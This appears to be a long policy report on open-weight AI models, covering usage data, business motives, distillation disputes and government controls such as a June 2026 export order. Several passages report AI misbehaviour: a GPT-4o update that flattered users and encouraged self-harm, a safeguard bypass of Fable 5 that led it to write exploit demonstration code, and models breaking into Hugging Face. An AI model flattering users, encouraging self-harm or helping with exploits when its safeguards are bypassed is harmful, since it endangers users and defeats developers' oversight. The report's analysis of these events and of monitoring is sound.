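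Dunivin doubts that a commitment to open science explains the rise. Use of Llama and Mistral fell between 2025 and 2026, while use of Chinese models grew. After adjustment for other factors, Chinese open models appeared in 37% of papers from Chinese institutions that used a single model family, and in 9% of such papers with no visible link to China. Many researchers also use models for routine jobs such as sorting text, which a closed model can do. The 44% is therefore a better measure of what is popular than of how much research depends on having the weights.

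### Who uses open models, and what they save

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted downloads of about 1,500 open language models from Hugging Face. By March 2026 the total had reached 2.04 billion, six times what it was a year earlier. Chinese models accounted for 1.15 billion, American ones for 723 million and European ones for 163 million. Alibaba's Qwen family alone had 942 million, about twice as many as Llama.

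Chinese developers took the lead in quality by December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 became the top-rated open model on Arena, a site where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. But American models still attract downloads. Six months after its release, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had about twenty times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model of similar size had at the same age.

Downloads are a crude measure of use. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, including those from automated tests, but a company that copies a model once and serves a million customers adds only one download. About three-quarters of downloads are of models with fewer than 10 billion weights, which are cheap to run and much less capable than the leading models. Surveys have problems too. In 2025 PyTorch publicised a finding that about 63% of companies use open models, but it came from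 a study that Meta commissioned while it was promoting Llama.

OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to hundreds of open and closed models through one account, publishes figures on actual use. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues analysed its records up to November 2025 in *State of AI* (2025). Later shares come from Gülen's *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (2026) and from weekly volumes in Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. The earlier and later figures do not form one series, because the later ones cover all Chinese models, open or not, and some cover only the most popular models.

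| Period | Chinese share of tokens | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest week, late 2024 | 1.2% | Open models, out of all traffic | Aubakirova and colleagues |
| Highest weeks, 2025 | Nearly 30% | Open models, out of all traffic | Aubakirova and colleagues |
| February 2026 | 61% | All Chinese models, among the top models | Gülen |
| Week to 22 November 2026 | 85% | All Chinese models, among the top nine | Yicai Global |
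| Week to 22 November 2026 | At least 53% | All Chinese models, out of all traffic | Yicai Global |

Open models process more tokens than closed models but bring in less money. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that the open-weight share of tokens rose from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. Closed models still took nearly three-quarters of the spending, which implies that their tokens cost roughly ten times as much as open models' tokens. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Anthropic alone had about 12% of the tokens and half the spending.

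Token counts also overstate how much work the cheap models do. Most tokens now come from agents, programs that call a model many times to finish one task and resend the same instructions and files each time. In October the average agent request contained 86,200 tokens, compared with 3,500 for a request from a person.

The average price on OpenRouter fell from $0.88 to $0.14 per million tokens between January and late November 2026. OpenRouter attributes 28% of the fall to customers moving to cheaper open models and 33% to cheaper handling of repeated text, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026). Customers used the lower prices to buy far more tokens, and total spending rose more than eightfold.

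But OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market in 2025, and its customers want to switch between models, so they are more willing than most to try a cheap new one. Yicai Global points out that OpenRouter's figures omit developers' own services, cloud platforms, consumer apps and models that firms run on their own machines. Leaving out ChatGPT makes open models look more popular than they are, but the omission of private copies has the opposite effect, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

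Frank Nagle, who helped produce the $8.8 trillion estimate for open-source software, has also estimated what companies could save by switching to open models. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) studied OpenRouter from May to September 2025, when closed models handled about 80% of the tokens. Closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models (Eastwood, *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?*). Open models scored about 90% as high as closed models on benchmarks when they came out, and usually caught up within months.

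The economists looked for customers who were using a closed model when an open one was cheaper and scored better on benchmarks. Moving all of them to the open models would have cut the average price by more than 70%. In a total market of $35.1 billion, this would have saved $24.8 billion in 2025. With other estimates of the market's size, the unrealised savings range from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion. Using a similar method, the economists estimated that open models were already saving only $350 million to $1.23 billion.

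The $24.8 billion estimate is best read as an upper limit on what firms were wasting. It assumes that the other 99% of the market resembles OpenRouter and that benchmarks capture everything customers care about. It also leaves out the cost of switching, which Nagle accepts can be large. A bank that has spent a year testing one model on its own documents may be right to keep it. Much of the predicted switching has since happened, at least on OpenRouter.

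### What closed laboratories have done, and what they borrowed

The most capable models are still closed. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks.

The year's most striking mathematical results also came from closed laboratories. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many problems are hard to solve even approximately, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026). In December Anthropic posted a paper by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, according to the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*. The companies did not release the models, but other researchers could build on the published mathematics. For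 example, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened an Anthropic model's proof that two standard assumptions about hard problems are false.

These laboratories depend heavily on earlier open work. Nagle and Yue list the free software behind most AI, including PyTorch, a toolkit Meta developed for training models, and vLLM, which runs them efficiently. OpenAI made PyTorch its standard in 2020. Its GPT models are built on the transformer (the "T" in GPT), an architecture that Google researchers published in 2017.

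There is much stronger historical evidence that open research and open software contributed to progress at the frontier than that published weights were necessary for it. OpenAI and Anthropic could have read DeepSeek's papers without downloading its models, and they now disclose too little about their training for outsiders to tell what they took from DeepSeek.

### Do open weights discourage investment?

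Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who is now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks open-weight models slow progress at the frontier. Just after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, he wrote on X that such models are "inherently decelerationist" because they "deter further AI capex", meaning the capital spending that funds the next advance. onusoz (2026), an X user who disagreed, reposted the text in full. Ball does accept that open models help existing AI reach people quickly, according to cloudmagazin (2026).

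An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. A laboratory spends $2 billion on a model and earns $100 million a week from it until a free model catches up. If that takes 27 weeks, the laboratory earns $2.7 billion and makes a profit. If it takes 13 weeks and the customers then leave, it earns $1.3 billion and loses money. Eastwood gives 27 and 13 weeks as the actual catch-up times a year apart, so Ball's worry is plausible. But much depends on how many customers leave. If the laboratory still earns a third as much each week for the rest of the year after a 13-week catch-up, it takes in another $1.3 billion and makes a profit.

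Ball expects that if open-weight models dominated, the state would end up paying for AI as a public service, and calls this "full AI communism".

Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, replies that a cheap and widely available product is not communism, and that private companies already supply plenty of free software. Linux copied much of what Windows did, yet investment moved to products built on Linux, such as Android and cloud computing. Stout also sees a contradiction in Ball's view. If customers value the best models, they will keep paying for them, and free models are little threat. If they switch to free models, they have decided that the extra quality is not worth the price.

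The second half of that reply is hasty. Customers may switch because someone has found a cheap way to copy an expensive advance, which would not show that the advance was worthless. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi argues that if the claims about distillation are right, open developers are "largely hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". The White House has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to make K3, although Ball doubts that this explains K3's quality. Linux is also an imperfect comparison, because no single company had to risk billions of dollars on each new version.

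So far, though, the evidence supports Stout. Closed models kept most of the spending on OpenRouter even after they lost most of the traffic. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and the plans Fortune reported in October 2026 total as much as $740 billion for the year. Investment might have grown faster without open competitors, and some of it pays for data centres that run open models. But if open weights deter investment, the effect is too small to see in these totals.

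### Why weights are not enough for science

James Landay, a director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), argues that open-weight models are not open enough. In HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), he calls publishing weights alone "open distribution". Researchers who have only the weights cannot study how the training data shaped a model's cultural assumptions or test a new architecture at full scale. Landay wants developers to also release the code, the tools, and either the training data or an account of it that outsiders can audit. He notes that the transformer and other major advances came from research that anyone could examine, and worries that the next generation will have only what a few companies choose to disclose.

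Most users seem content without the training data. Lambert and Brand counted 14.8 million downloads for Ai2, the developer of the fully open OLMo, between August 2025 and March 2026. Qwen, which doesn't release its training data, had ten times as many in February alone. But downloads are a poor measure of scientific value, since a model with few users can still make an important experiment possible.

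A 2023 experiment with Pythia illustrates Landay's point. Stella Biderman and colleagues, who developed the model, had published its training data, its code and many partly trained versions. They took some of those versions and repeated the last part of the training with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. The resulting models showed less gender bias on a standard test, which is direct evidence that the wording of the data had caused some of the bias. Nobody outside Alibaba or Moonshot could do the same with Qwen or Kimi, because the companies have not published the training data. Even with the data, repeating a small part of Kimi K3's training would be too expensive for most universities, since it has over 200 times as many weights as the largest Pythia model.

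## Why do some companies publish their models while others refuse?

Companies tend to publish a model when they earn their money from something else, such as chips, cloud computing or advertising, and to keep it closed when they sell the model itself. Several do both, giving away one model and charging for a better one. Fear of misuse also plays a part, but it is hard to tell how large a part, because some of the companies that warn about open models make money from closed ones.

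### What a company gains by giving a model away

In 2002 the programmer Joel Spolsky pointed out that a company benefits when the things people buy alongside its product become cheap. Car makers, for example, benefit from cheap petrol. Anyone who uses AI needs both a model and chips to run it on, so a chip maker gains if the model is free.

Suppose a closed service charges $10 for a million tokens and spends $2 of that on chips (these numbers are invented). Customers who buy 100 million tokens pay $1,000, of which the chip maker gets $200. Then someone publishes an equally good model, and competing hosts push the price down to $3, of which $2 still goes to chips. If customers now buy four times as many tokens, they pay $1,200 and the chip maker gets $800. The chip maker's gain would disappear if the open model needed only a quarter as many chips per token. But demand for cheap tokens seems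 to be enormous, since OpenRouter's customers spent far more in total as prices fell.

Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, is the clearest case. In the quarter to October 2026, it took $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion revenue from data centres. It also develops its own open models, called Nemotron, and has published three trillion tokens of training data for the third generation, according to TechRadar. In September it agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Estrada (2026) calculated in Fortune that the price was about 86 times the website's annual revenue, so Nvidia was mostly paying for the site's position at the centre of open AI.

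Analysts who spoke to The Daily Upside saw two motives for Nvidia's deal to acquire Hugging Face. Cheap open models draw money away from OpenAI and Anthropic, which might otherwise spend it designing chips to replace Nvidia's. Open models also bring in smaller customers, which matters to Nvidia because its biggest customers are already designing their own chips. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), promised that developers would not need Nvidia chips to use Hugging Face.

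Alibaba has a similar reason to publish Qwen. The company is China's largest cloud provider, and some firms that adopt a free model will rent Alibaba's machines to run it. Alibaba has kept some of its strongest models, such as Qwen3-Max, for paying customers.

Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote in July 2024 that publishing its Llama models did not undercut Meta's income, because Meta did not sell access to models. He complained that Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for phones, and he did not want to depend on another company's closed system again. Earlier that year he had told investors that openness also helped Meta recruit, since researchers like to work on systems that other people will use. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has also said that openness helps attract talent.

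Meta has since become more cautious. Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025, and Meta spent heavily on hiring a new research team. That July, Zuckerberg cited safety when he wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta kept the new team's first model, Muse Spark, closed and later released Muse Spark Open. Safety may well have been a reason, but Meta was also spending far more on its models by then and had more to lose by giving them away.

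A latecomer has few paying customers to lose by publishing its model. Moonshot kept its early models closed, and its Kimi chatbot was among the most popular in China until DeepSeek's free R1 drew users away in early 2025. That July, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2, which let foreign developers try its work without sending their data to a start-up in Beijing. Moonshot still wants payment from the businesses most able to undercut it. The licence for Kimi K3 requires companies with high revenue from reselling the model as a service to sign a separate agreement, according to *Open weights, open questions*, an article in the legal-technology publication ComplexDiscovery.

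OpenAI returned to open weights partly because of the same competition. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit days after R1 came out that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. It released gpt-oss in August 2025, two days before GPT-5. By OpenAI's account, the larger gpt-oss model roughly matched o4-mini, a small model the company already sold, so anyone who wanted its best model still had to pay.

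### Why other companies keep their weights

A closed developer has to recover the cost of training through its prices. If it published the weights, other companies could offer the same model for little more than the cost of machines and electricity, and the developer would have to nearly match their prices.

Developers also want to keep their methods from competitors. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, architecture, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected that to change. Protecting methods is a better reason to withhold papers and data than to withhold weights, which reveal a model's architecture but not how the developer trained it.

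The third reason companies withhold their models is the risk of misuse. In July 2025 Altman postponed gpt-oss for more safety tests, explaining that OpenAI could not take back the weights after releasing them.

In an internal memo that leaked in May 2023, a Google engineer argued that keeping models closed would not protect the company for long. "We have no moat, and neither does OpenAI," he wrote, using business slang for an advantage that keeps competitors out. Within weeks of the Llama leak, hobbyists had run the model on laptops and fine-tuned it for around $100 using low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The engineer expected few people to pay for a restricted model when a free one was nearly as good. He wanted Google to publish small models and benefit from outsiders' improvements, as he thought Meta was already doing.

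The memo overrated the hobbyists' models. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley found later that month that models fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers impressed human raters by copying its style, but closed little of the gap with ChatGPT on tests of knowledge and reasoning. The engineer was right that older capabilities would become very cheap. But closed developers still take most of the spending on OpenRouter, so a lead is very valuable while it lasts. Google eventually followed part of the advice. It has published small open models, called Gemma, since 2024, but keeps its Gemini models closed.

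| Company | Main source of income | Examples of open models | Examples of closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | Nemotron | |
| Alibaba | Online shopping and cloud | Qwen | Qwen3-Max |
| Meta | Advertising | Llama, Muse Spark Open | Muse Spark |
| Google | Advertising and cloud | Gemma | Gemini |
| Moonshot | Access to its models | Kimi K2, Kimi K3 | Early Kimi models |
| OpenAI | Access to its models | gpt-oss | GPT-6 Astra |
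| Anthropic | Access to its models | | Claude |

Moonshot fits the pattern worst, because it sells access to the same models it gives away. Few customers own enough machines to run Kimi K3 themselves, and Moonshot may be relying on that.

### The industry's letter

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and American officials were soon discussing whether to ban Chinese open models. On 24 July Jensen Huang used his first post on X to share a letter he had helped write, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It asks the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, and pay for shared datasets and testing tools.

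The signatories argue that open weights let a hospital or small business use advanced AI without training a model or paying frontier prices for every task. They also argue that open models create competition among developers, cloud companies and chip makers, and that customers who hold the weights can keep their data to themselves and avoid depending on one supplier. The evidence on prices supports the claim about cost, and the claim about control follows almost directly from having the weights.

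They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". A developer loses control of the weights on release, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability. They also argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, since intruders can breach those too, and that outsiders find more faults in a model they can examine. Three days before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that its models broke into Hugging Face, where an open Chinese model helped with the response. The incident is an example of open models helping defenders, but it cannot establish that openness helps them more than attackers. The letter discusses cyberattacks and does not mention biological weapons.

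The first 25 companies and organisations to sign the open-weights letter included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mistral, Mozilla and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (James, 2026) reports that none of them sold access to a closed frontier model. That is true only of models they had developed themselves, because Microsoft resells OpenAI's models and owns part of OpenAI.

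The number of signatories roughly doubled within a day, with Google and OpenAI among those joining. OpenAI's signature was a surprise because Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had come out only two days before the letter. Altman wrote that he wanted the United States to win with both open and proprietary models. The letter had 77 signatories by 28 July, and a later copy on Microsoft's website has more than 250, now including Amazon. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign.

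### What Dario Amodei fears more

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement the company published on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, give customers more control and, at least for some uses, strengthen competition.

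Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. This danger does not depend on whether anyone publishes the weights. He suggested that the most dangerous model might be one that a Chinese company trains in secret and gives only to the army and the security ministry.

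He also worries that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models may have serious alignment problems, pursuing aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open models may be riskier than closed ones in these respects, because developers can hardly monitor them and cannot withdraw them. But barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, because terrorists are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses.

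Amodei proposed three measures instead of a ban:

- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling.
- It should act against distillation on an industrial scale.
- Developers should have to test every sufficiently capable model before release, whether open or closed.

Amodei disagrees most sharply with the letter about defence. He argued that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a vaccine campaign takes years even if all goes well. Defenders with the same model would still have to manufacture and distribute the vaccine. This is a good objection to any general claim that broad access favours defenders. It doesn't show that current open models can give such help, and he wants to settle that question by testing.

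### The quarrel over distillation

A developer can distil a closed model through ordinary accounts, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI complained to Congress about DeepSeek the same month.

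Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made the accusation about Kimi K3 on 22 July, writing, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable." Anthropic's head of policy called the alleged conduct "IP theft and industrial espionage". A Moonshot executive, Huang Zhenxin, had denied distillation the day before and credited the model's own architecture. According to a CNN report cited by ComplexDiscovery, several researchers doubted that Moonshot had enough time for distillation between Fable 5's public release and K3's completion. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports strong suspicions of large-scale distillation, but no evidence that Moonshot trained K3 on Mythos, another of Anthropic's most powerful models.

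According to Anthropic's February figures, Moonshot used 3.4 million exchanges for distillation. That is over four times the number of examples DeepSeek used in R1's larger fine-tuning stage, so it could noticeably improve a model's reasoning or coding. But if each exchange produced an answer of 2,000 tokens, Moonshot collected 6.8 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of the trillions needed for basic training. Even if every accusation is true, Moonshot must have done most of the work of building a large model itself.

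Some distillation is accidental. DeepSeek wrote in its published paper on R1 that it had not deliberately trained the underlying model on another model's output, but that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

Closed laboratories have tried several countermeasures. Since 2024 OpenAI has hidden the full reasoning of its reasoning models and shown users a summary, partly to protect its competitive advantage. It also asks some customers to verify their identity. Anthropic uses software to detect bulk collection, shares what it learns with other companies, and is working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training. These measures also affect honest customers, such as researchers who cannot check how a model reached its answer because they see only a summary.

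The July letter defends distillation as a normal way to improve and evaluate models, part of a long tradition of learning from existing technology. It accepts that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a real problem and calls for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" to address them. Amodei says he wants the same thing. The two sides therefore mostly disagree about which distillation counts as unlawful, and the letter does not define the term.

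The law does not yet give laboratories much help against distillation. Creating fake accounts breaks a contract and may be fraud, but American copyright protects only work with a human author, so a laboratory may not own its model's answers. Critics also find the complaint hypocritical, because closed laboratories trained their own models on books and websites without asking. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites. This criticism is a fair objection to calling distillation theft, but it does not address Amodei's worry that distillation helps China get around limits on chips.

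### Who profits from each argument?

David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned of "regulatory capture", in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competitors. Amodei denies that Anthropic wants this, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). His proposals are better evidence of what Anthropic wants than his denial is.

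Two of the three measures would help Anthropic's business. Action against distillation would protect its models directly, and chip controls would hold back its Chinese competitors while costing Nvidia sales. Mandatory testing would cost Anthropic money too, but the tests might be harder for open models to pass, because their developers cannot rely on safeguards that users can remove. But Amodei rejects the ban on Chinese models, which would probably have helped Anthropic's sales most. Worries about releasing weights also predate the business of selling access to models. OpenAI had no commercial model to protect when it held back GPT-2 in 2019.

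The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible, and also thinks that restricting access may favour large AI companies. Restrictions that benefit these companies may still be justified, depending on the evidence of harm.

Advocates of open models have just as much money at stake. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips, CoreWeave and Together AI rent out machines or host models, and the venture capital firms among them have invested in start-ups that want cheaper AI. Nvidia has warned that restrictions on open and Chinese models could hurt its business, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* (2026). Nearly 200 start-ups wrote separately to President Trump to oppose a ban on Chinese models. They mostly buy AI rather than sell hardware, but they too would save money.

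Google and OpenAI signed the letter although open models compete with their main products, which makes it look less like a sales pitch. But signing required little of them, because both already publish smaller models and the letter does not commit anyone to releasing a frontier one. Admissions that go against a company's interest are more credible. The signatories accept that nobody can recall a model's weights after release, and Amodei accepts that most of the economic case for open models is right.

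Nvidia also earns money from closed models. In August it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for a data centre campus that OpenAI will lease for 20 years (Averre, 2026, *Jensen Huang Faces Congress. Can Washington Afford to Take Him On?*, Newsweek). The deal fits Huang's stated view that the world needs both open and closed frontier models, both of which need chips.

There is no sign that Jensen Huang's brief departure from Nvidia changed the company's support for open models. Nvidia announced his resignation on 12 November 2026 and made its finance chief, Colette Kress, interim chief executive. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that the board cited personal conduct and said it did not intend to reinstate him. Kress promised customers and investors continuity while he was away. Huang returned eleven days after resigning,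 after Trump intervened on his behalf, as reported by Newsweek and by PBS News in *Trump's intervention on behalf of Jensen Huang* (2026).

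## What control do governments lose when weights are published?

A government can control a closed model through the company that runs it. It can order the company to hand over a suspect's conversations, or to cut off a customer, a country or everyone. Once the weights are public, this no longer works, because people who have copies can run the model without the company. The developer keeps some influence, mostly by persuading users to install better versions.

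### What happens to each control

Users of a closed model send every request to machines that the developer can monitor for abuse. In early 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft found and disrupted several groups of state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI later told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency, that this would have been impossible if the weights had been public, since the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware. *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of NTIA's 2024 report on open models, cites this comment but notes that the hackers had used closed models anyway, so some adversaries may prefer them even when open ones are available.

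Developers can also repair a closed model for everyone at once. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the old version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the company's open model gpt-oss-120b, which had over three million downloads a month. If that model had had a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have made anyone switch.

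| Control | Closed model | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing who gets access | The developer can check identities and refuse customers | Anyone can get a copy. A licence can forbid some uses but cannot prevent them |
| Monitoring use | The developer can log every request | Nobody can monitor private copies. Companies that host the model can log their own customers' requests |
| Banning users | The developer can close an account | A host can close an account, but the user can go to another host or run a private copy |
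| Correcting faults | The developer can replace the model for everyone | The developer can offer a new version, and users decide whether to install it |
| Withdrawing the model | The developer can switch it off | Websites can remove the file, but existing copies still work |

Closed services usually also run separate filters that check requests and answers. A developer can publish its filters with the weights, but users can leave them out. Users can also shrink the model to run on cheaper machines or build it into an agent without the developer knowing. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal to keep the most powerful models closed, argues that the safety of the released model then matters less than whether anyone can still control what others make from it.

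The hosts in the table matter because few people own enough hardware to run the largest open models themselves. A government can pressure the hosts within its borders, but not a laboratory or an army that has its own machines.

Developers have looked for other ways to keep track of their models. To fingerprint a model, a developer trains it to give an unusual answer to a secret question. A service that gives the same answer is probably running that model. A watermark slightly alters the model's choice of words in a pattern that software can detect. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that both are harder to maintain in open models than behind an API. It also suggests watching for abuse of similar closed models, since people may be misusing private copies of open models in the same way. That could alert a government to a new kind of misuse, but it would rarely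 identify the person responsible.

### Why nobody can take the weights back

Published weights are a file that can be copied, and each copy works without any contact with the developer. The weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 take up 1.51 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive and downloads in less than three and a half hours at one gigabit per second. *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, by the European think tank CFG, describes how copies spread through mirror sites, torrents and other file-sharing networks that have no central operator.

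A single surviving copy of a model is enough for everyone else to get it again, so a law that orders people to delete the model has to eliminate every copy. Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded it, and each has a 99.9% chance of obeying, far higher than any real law would achieve. On average, ten copies survive. If the owners decide independently, the chance that every copy disappears is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about one in 22,000. After Llama leaked in 2023, Meta sent takedown notices, but people went on sharing it.

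Removing a model from popular websites can still be worthwhile because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Most users also move to better models within a year or two, so an ordinary fault in an old model gradually stops mattering. A dangerous capability remains a concern for longer, because someone who wants it has no reason to upgrade.

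### The order of June 2026

The American government used nearly all of these controls in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

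The government learned of their report. An official told Axios that the administration had failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then put both versions under export controls, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026).

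Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

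Anthropic objected that the government was recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over a minor weakness. It tested eight other models, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot's open-weight K2 series, and found that all of them could write the same demonstration code. If these results are right, the order denied people a capability they could still get from a Chinese model. Anthropic had an interest in finding this, but others can easily check its comparison.

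Anthropic and the government then worked on a fix. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks suspicious requests. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the classifier stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to tell the government about any malicious use it found, to search for security risks and deal with them, and to help write standards for later models, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

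Within nineteen days, Anthropic took a closed model offline, repaired it, and restored access first for selected customers and then for everyone. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the order could have stopped the company from distributing more copies, but it could not have removed the thousands already in circulation.

The Chinese company Z.ai, which is on an American trade blacklist, began offering GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers on 13 June, the day after the order. It published the weights on 16 June under the permissive MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026). Many accounts treat the two dates as one. The model's documentation is quoted by SemiAnalysis as offering "no regional limits, technical access without borders".

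Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, insist that the timing was no coincidence. But GLM-5.2, with 753 billion weights, would have taken too long to train for the order to have influenced more than its release date and advertising. It was also not a full replacement for Fable 5, since it handles only text and ranked just behind Fable 5 in a comparison of web development. But a foreign company that downloaded it could be sure that neither Washington nor Z.ai would switch it off.

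### What foreign customers learned

European politicians had worried for some time about an American "kill switch", the power to cut foreigners off from American technology. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it, as Nolan (2026) reported in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*.

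Few foreigners seemed to share Washington's concern about what the model could do. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, drew on a workshop held five days after the order. It found that the international reaction was mainly about the kill switch. Many middle powers (countries with some influence but no frontier AI industry) regard catastrophic risks as remote compared with the risk of losing access.

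Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, considers the alarm overblown. Reiners argues that officials overreacted to a report of a security problem and used the only tool they had, and that a government that wanted to bully its allies could do so without shutting down one of its most valuable companies. That is probably right about the motive, but a hospital that loses its software has the same problem whatever the motive. The European Union's most senior digital official later asked Washington for guarantees of access to American chips and models, but did not get any.

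OpenAI agreed to let the government approve every customer for GPT-5.6, according to *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*, an Agence France-Presse report published by eNCA. The article quotes business customers who had become more interested in open models, and reports that the share of OpenRouter traffic going to Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. Most of those months came before the order, and open models were already much cheaper, so the fall is weak evidence of the kill switch's effect.

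### Different fears need different remedies

A government worried about open models may fear criminals, rival states, its own citizens or the model's maker. Officials often speak of these as a single danger, but a measure that helps against one can be useless against another.

Publishing a model's weights helps criminals and terrorists because nobody can monitor how they use the model or ban them from using it. They will also ignore licences and rules about which models businesses may use. The measures most likely to help are those taken before release, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and keeping dangerous material out of the training data, and those that make attacks harder to carry out. For example, software companies can fix vulnerabilities faster, and firms that sell synthetic DNA can check what customers order.

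Rival states have their own experts and computers, and the NTIA worried in 2024 that they would use them to adapt American open models for target recognition, combat simulation and drone swarms. They would also save the cost of training, which would weaken the American controls on chip exports. A licence offers little protection. CFG recalls allegations that Meta's models were used in military applications although the licence prohibited this. The obvious remedy, keeping the best American weights private and guarding them against theft, would deny China much less now than in 2024. Many American open models were then better than most closed models made elsewhere, but the strongest open models are now Chinese. The NTIA also admitted that it did not know how much open models added to rivals' military research.

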